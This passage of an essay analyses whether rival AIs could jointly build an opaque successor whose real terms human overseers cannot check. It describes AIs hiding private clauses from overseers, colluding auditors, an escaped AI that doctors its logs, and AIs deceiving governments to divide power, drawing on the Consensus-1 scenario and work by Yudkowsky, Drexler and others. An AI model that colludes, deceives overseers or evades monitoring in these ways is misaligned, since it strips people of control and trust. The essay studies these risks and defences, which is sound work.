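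The discussion also produced a toy version that works for the quota deal. A neutral service builds a machine from any text that a player submits, and builds a single machine if both texts are the same. Each player can then let its machine move for it. Suppose both submit "keep the deal if both players have handed over their moves, and otherwise cheat". If both hand over their moves, each scores 3. If B keeps control of its move or submits a different text, the machine cheats for A and B scores at most 1. Like CliqueBot, this depends on matching texts, but A and B write the text together, so a stray space is unlikely to ruin the deal.

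Step 4 is harder because B could keep a copy of itself running on an undeclared computer, and A couldn't detect that by watching J's construction.

Dai's comparison also works best for a program whose goals are written in its text. If J is a neural network, A and B can watch every step of its training and still not know what goals it ended up with. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an online essay, avoids this problem by assuming that very capable AIs will have learned to state their own values exactly and to build a successor that has them. In a footnote, it concedes that each builder might try to sabotage the successor in its own favour. It responds that countries sometimes manage to agree on treaties. It also suggests that cryptography might let the builders approve the successor only if it has the advertised values, but nobody today has such a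 test for a large network.

Dai suggested that a whole society of AIs might merge into one in this way. Minds that can't merge could instead rewrite themselves to share a goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to confirm the change. But Dai noticed that once only two groups were left, no third party would remain. People might be able to do some of the third party's job, such as guarding the building and counting the chips, but not the part that involves reading the code.

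### What an onlooker sees

Suppose A and B let H onto the site. H can count the chips, take a hash of J's program and confirm that both builders approved the same file. With attestation, H can later check that J is still running this file. H can know as much as B does about all of these points.

H wasn't part of the bargaining, though. Suppose A and B announce that J will split the computing budget equally, but privately agree that J will stop reporting to H once the budget reaches 10,000 processors. Until then, J behaves exactly as it would without the private clause. H could find the clause if J were a short program, but probably not if J were a large network. Asking for a proof wouldn't help unless H thought to ask about this clause, because any proof covers only the properties specified.

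AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) works through a case like this in detail, using a fictional scenario set in 2027 and after. The story has three main AIs. Elara-3 is loyal to the United States. Agent-4, which an American company built and then had to shut down, has escaped and has its own goals. Deep-2 runs much of China's leading AI company and secretly works with Agent-4.

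In the story, Agent-4 and Deep-2 first combine hundreds of thousands of their copies in something like a corporate merger. They don't need to read each other's goals, because neither can take power alone, so each gains by continuing to cooperate. That no longer works when they bargain with Elara-3, because one side might soon become strong enough to break any agreement. All three want something that will hold even then.

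Their solution is Consensus-1, a new AI that they design together. Its public job is to enforce an AI arms-control treaty. It will also enforce a division of outer space, with 50% for Deep-2, 25% for Agent-4 and 25% for Elara-3 to manage for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 reports the whole deal to the White House. The other two tell their host governments only about the treaty.

At first, governments enforce the treaty in ways that anyone can inspect. They shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a new model. Tamper-resistant devices on the servers later replace these measures, followed by new chips that can run only Consensus-1. All of these controls show what the hardware is doing, but not what goals Consensus-1 has.

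| | The three AIs | Top US officials | Other governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is anyone training a new AI? | Can check | Can check | Can check |
| Is there a deal to divide space? | Know, because they made it | Know, because Elara-3 told them | Don't know |
| Will Consensus-1 honour that deal? | Fairly certain | Must rely on Elara-3 | Don't know to ask |

In the story, even the builders of Consensus-1 are only "fairly certain" that they put the deal into its goals, because giving an AI the intended goals is difficult. In this version they succeed. China's rulers lose power and find out too late that Deep-2 betrayed them, and people never get three-quarters of space.

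The scenario's author, Steven, says the governments accept Consensus-1 because they think the treaty is much narrower than it is, because the AIs can easily trick them, and because they have few alternatives to war. Only the second reason is about legibility. Better tools for reading Consensus-1 might not have changed the decision of a government whose other choice was a war it expected to lose.

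A story can't show that any of this is likely. Steven says he tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected many nations, and ran into problems with both, though he says this might reflect a lack of imagination. He also let the deal hold partly because the alternative was harder to model. Daniel, a colleague who comments on the story, found the sequence a bit too fast and too optimistic. Still, the story makes clear that officials can inspect every building involved and know nothing about the most important agreement.

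### Why people might not get a seat

Yudkowsky thinks people can't take part in such agreements. In point 34 of *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect disaster, he says that people can't reason reliably about the code of superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any person. He expects that 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

Rob Bensinger gave a more specific version when a reader asked what could convince someone of this. In his example, an AI discovers a weapon that could destroy all people and all rival AIs. It has already bound itself never to use such a weapon against any agent that can confirm this commitment by inspecting the AI's code and has verifiably made the same commitment. Other AIs may meet both conditions, but people meet neither.

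The first condition excludes people because they can't confirm the AI's commitments. A commitment they can't confirm won't change how they behave, so the AI gains nothing by extending it to them. The second excludes people because the AI can't inspect them. Better tools for H wouldn't help with this, because H has no source code to show. People would need some other way to bind themselves, such as giving control of their own weapons to a system that the AI can inspect.

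The essay on AIs allying against humans accepts that any of the AIs could include people in their agreement, for example by giving them the method for checking a successor's values. It argues that none would want to, because adding a fourth party to an equal split among three would reduce each share from a third to a quarter. This holds only if none of the AIs cares about people and people have nothing the AIs need. If even one AI cared about people, as Elara-3 does, it could bring them into the agreement.

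The same essay also gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on reading code. Powerful parties talk to each other far more often than they talk to weak ones, so by the time a weak party returns with an offer, the powerful ones have already traded it away for something better. The essay's example is a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers against each other and loses to both. A commenter objected that colonial powers did fight each other, often with local allies, and that some peoples did much better than others depending on whom they sided with. This seems historically right but offers little comfort, since one could reply that the colonised seldom ended up better off.

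### Auditors for people

The most natural reply to Yudkowsky is that people could have an AI read the code for them. H might not understand J, but H's auditor, an AI about as capable as A and B, could. People already rely on doctors and engineers whose reasoning they can't follow.

This moves the difficulty to the auditor. Yudkowsky's point 35 describes how the audit could go wrong. Suppose one AI designs a machine and another checks the design on people's behalf. The designer could hide in the design the code for a jointly built successor, a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the designer and the checker. A superhuman checker would see this code and approve the design in return for its share, while people would see only the approval.

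More auditors help only if they fail in different ways. Suppose each of two auditors misses a hidden clause 10% of the time. Both will miss it 1% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time if they are versions of the same model with the same blind spots, in which case the second auditor doesn't help H. In the economic model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), using AI to verify AI makes the share of checked work look stable while real alignment falls, because the checker and the worker share their errors.

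The Consensus-1 story includes such an audit before the treaty. The US government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 evaluate each other, on copies isolated from their networks so that they can't collude. In a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken people months to devise. Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is hostile, but Agent-4 has already doctored its logs, and it draws attention to everything in Elara-3's record that looks suspicious. Human scientists find the results ambiguous. The President shuts Agent-4 down anyway, which is the right decision. Chinese researchers ask their own AI to interpret the same published results, and it steers them towards the wrong decision.

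Steven counts truth as an advantage for the honest side, since false stories contain inconsistencies that reality doesn't. An auditor can make better use of this advantage by pointing to something people can confirm, such as the clause's exact location in J's program and an input that triggers it. H then has to trust the auditor only when it reports finding nothing, but a bribed auditor would report the same thing.

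### Keeping AIs from colluding

Eric Drexler's answer is to arrange the AIs so that a bribe is hard to offer. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) argues that people don't need to trust any single AI, and that collusion among many varied ones can readily be avoided. Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder:

| Easier | Harder |
|---|---|
| Few AIs | Many AIs |
| Works even if some refuse | Fails if any refuses |
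| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
| Free communication | Few, controlled channels |
| Repeated decisions, visible actions | Single decisions, little visible |
| All know these circumstances | Little shared knowledge of them |

Under this approach, some AIs compete to propose plans, others compete to find faults in them, and people choose among the plans. More AIs carry out the chosen plan in small steps, and separate ones monitor progress and report to people. A commenter on the essay about AIs allying against humans says ordinary software already works similarly, in that a program receives a short request, answers it and forgets it. An AI that assesses one hospital patient and then one bridge has little chance to plot if it keeps no memory of either task and isn't told who asked.

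Secure joint construction needs nearly everything in the left-hand column. A and B have to find each other, bargain at length, watch each other's actions and know that they are both watching. If people could keep AIs in the right-hand column, A and B would not build J without people knowing.

Critics answered that if 20 entities much smarter than people would all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to think people could arrange for them not to. Drexler replied that he claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so one that fails doesn't refute him. That is logically sound, but H needs to know whether the arrangement companies actually use is one that prevents collusion. Another participant pointed out that copies of the same model may have no reason to betray each other, that language models learn from much the same text, and that companies will connect models to the internet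 because it is profitable. Drexler's case assumes that people design the whole system and control what goes into each part. It doesn't cover A and B, because they work for rival companies and nobody has told those companies to keep them apart.

### Growing up under human law

A third reply is that AIs won't suddenly gain the ability to read each other perfectly. If coordination improves gradually, people will see agents starting to merge while the results are still small, and can make rules about merging. AIs would also develop within existing laws, and even the powerful usually lose less by following the law than by fighting. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, accepts that AIs may come to control a large part of the economy, but says that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

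Bensinger replied that AIs might obey human law for eight years because they are too weak to do otherwise, then negotiate a new legal system among themselves once they are collectively stronger than humanity. On this view, their upbringing makes no difference. The reply about institutions therefore depends on either the AIs coming to value the rules for their own sake or people using the early years to set limits that still work later. For H, such a limit might be a law that bars any AI from transferring its resources to a successor until independent auditors have examined the successor. That law would be much easier to pass before any such successor existed.

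### When it pays to stay readable

None of these replies gives A a reason of its own to let H read J. It has one if people hold something that it wants and they insist on checking before they deal. A stays readable as long as

```
gain from deals that people must check > cost of staying readable
```

Suppose, for illustration, that A's deals are worth 100 a year in total, and that the share people must check equals their share of the world's resources. Suppose also that A loses 6 a year because staying readable makes its work slower or weaker. While people hold half of the resources, staying readable gains A 50 and loses it 6. The gain and the loss are equal when people hold 6%, and below that A does better by giving up its business with people.

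Economic growth could change this. If all of A's deals became worth ten times as much, people's smaller share would still be a large amount, and whether that kept A readable would depend on how the cost grew:

| People's share | Deals worth 100, cost 6 | Deals worth 1,000, cost 6 | Deals worth 1,000, cost 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Gains 50: readable | Gains 500: readable | Gains 500: readable |
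| 20% | Gains 20: readable | Gains 200: readable | Gains 200: readable |
| 5% | Gains 5: not readable | Gains 50: readable | Gains 50: not readable |
| 0.5% | Gains 0.5: not readable | Gains 5: not readable | Gains 5: not readable |

If readability takes a fixed amount of resources, like writing one good explanation of J, growth keeps it worthwhile for a long time. If it takes a constant fraction of everything A does, growth doesn't help and only people's share of resources matters. The legibility tax in the experiment with provers and verifiers looks more like a constant fraction, because it took the form of lower accuracy. So research that reduces the resources needed for readability would help people keep understanding AIs even as people's share of resources shrinks.

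A could also get around the inequality by building one readable agent to deal with people and leaving J as opaque as A likes. H would then understand that agent but not J. To prevent this, people would have to insist on checking whatever controls the resources, as well as the agent that signs the contract.

People also need a reason to read. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, someone checks a piece of AI work only if the check costs less than its budget, which depends on how much the deployer stands to lose. Suppose a proper review of J takes an expert 40 hours at $200 an hour, or $8,000. If H's organisation has $5,000 at stake, it won't commission the review, even if J is perfectly readable. In the model, checking also becomes more expensive, because people learn to check by doing junior work, which AI takes over first. But a company has more reason to check J if liability laws make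 it pay for J's mistakes. These are predictions from a model, and the size of each effect is unknown.

The law could also require checks on deals in which people have no share. If people owned 5% of resources but the law covered 40% of deals, A would gain 40 by staying readable, far more than the 6 it would give up to do so. This works only as long as the law is enforced.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. A government that lives on oil revenue needs its taxpayers less and tends to listen to them less. If AIs did most of the work, every government could end up in that position. People would still vote, but governments would be under less pressure to respond to their votes. Kulveit and colleagues also expect law to drift towards rules that suit machines better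 than human readers, and warn that people may need more AI to review an AI's decisions.

People would lose relative power this way, even though they could be richer than ever while it happened. Nobody would have to attack them. A and B could build J openly and legally, and its opacity would save them a little more.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions how far this would go, pointing out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled for a decade, people's share would stop falling and their institutions would have time to catch up. Kulveit and colleagues describe a pressure, and the invented numbers above illustrate only its direction. Neither gives a date at which people's share gets too small.

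### Three long-run outcomes

In the best case for H, people can check J for themselves because its design includes a short rulebook they can read, a gate that enforces it, and proofs that a small checker can confirm. This holds even if no one understands the network behind the gate. People must keep enough economic or legal power to insist on such a design, and they must know what to put in the rulebook. This design suits a narrow successor, such as one that only allocates computing time, much better than one that runs a country.

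People might instead rely on what AI delegates tell them. The White House does this in the Consensus-1 story, where everything it knows about the division of space comes from Elara-3. Its choice was well informed only because Elara-3 was honest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes this kind of reliance from disempowerment by whether people can still change the objectives and the rules. If H can dismiss an auditor, appoint another and stop J on the new auditor's advice, H still has authority even though it has delegated the reading.

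H can also gradually give up that authority. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AIs acting alone. If the assistants gradually shape what those teams value, and the teams win because they are more efficient, important work could drift away from human values even though every team includes a person. Similarly, if an overseer asks an auditor what J does, then what to think of it, and then what to do about it, the auditor may in effect be making every decision the overseer signs.

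People might also be unable to see what is happening at all, as is true of every government except the American one in the story. They could stay numerous and prosperous while J made the important decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls such a loss of influence permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain it. With a jointly built successor they might well have none, because A and B would be gone and J would hold the resources.

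For a successor as complex as Consensus-1, the second outcome looks like the best people can hope for with present methods. It could turn into the third without H noticing, because an honest auditor and a corrupted one can send identical reports. H's main defence is to test its auditors by hiding a clause in a practice successor and seeing whether they report it. Anthropic's auditing agent usually missed the motive planted for it to find, so auditors are not yet good enough. The practice successor also has to look real, because an auditor that recognised the test could report every planted clause and still stay silent about J.
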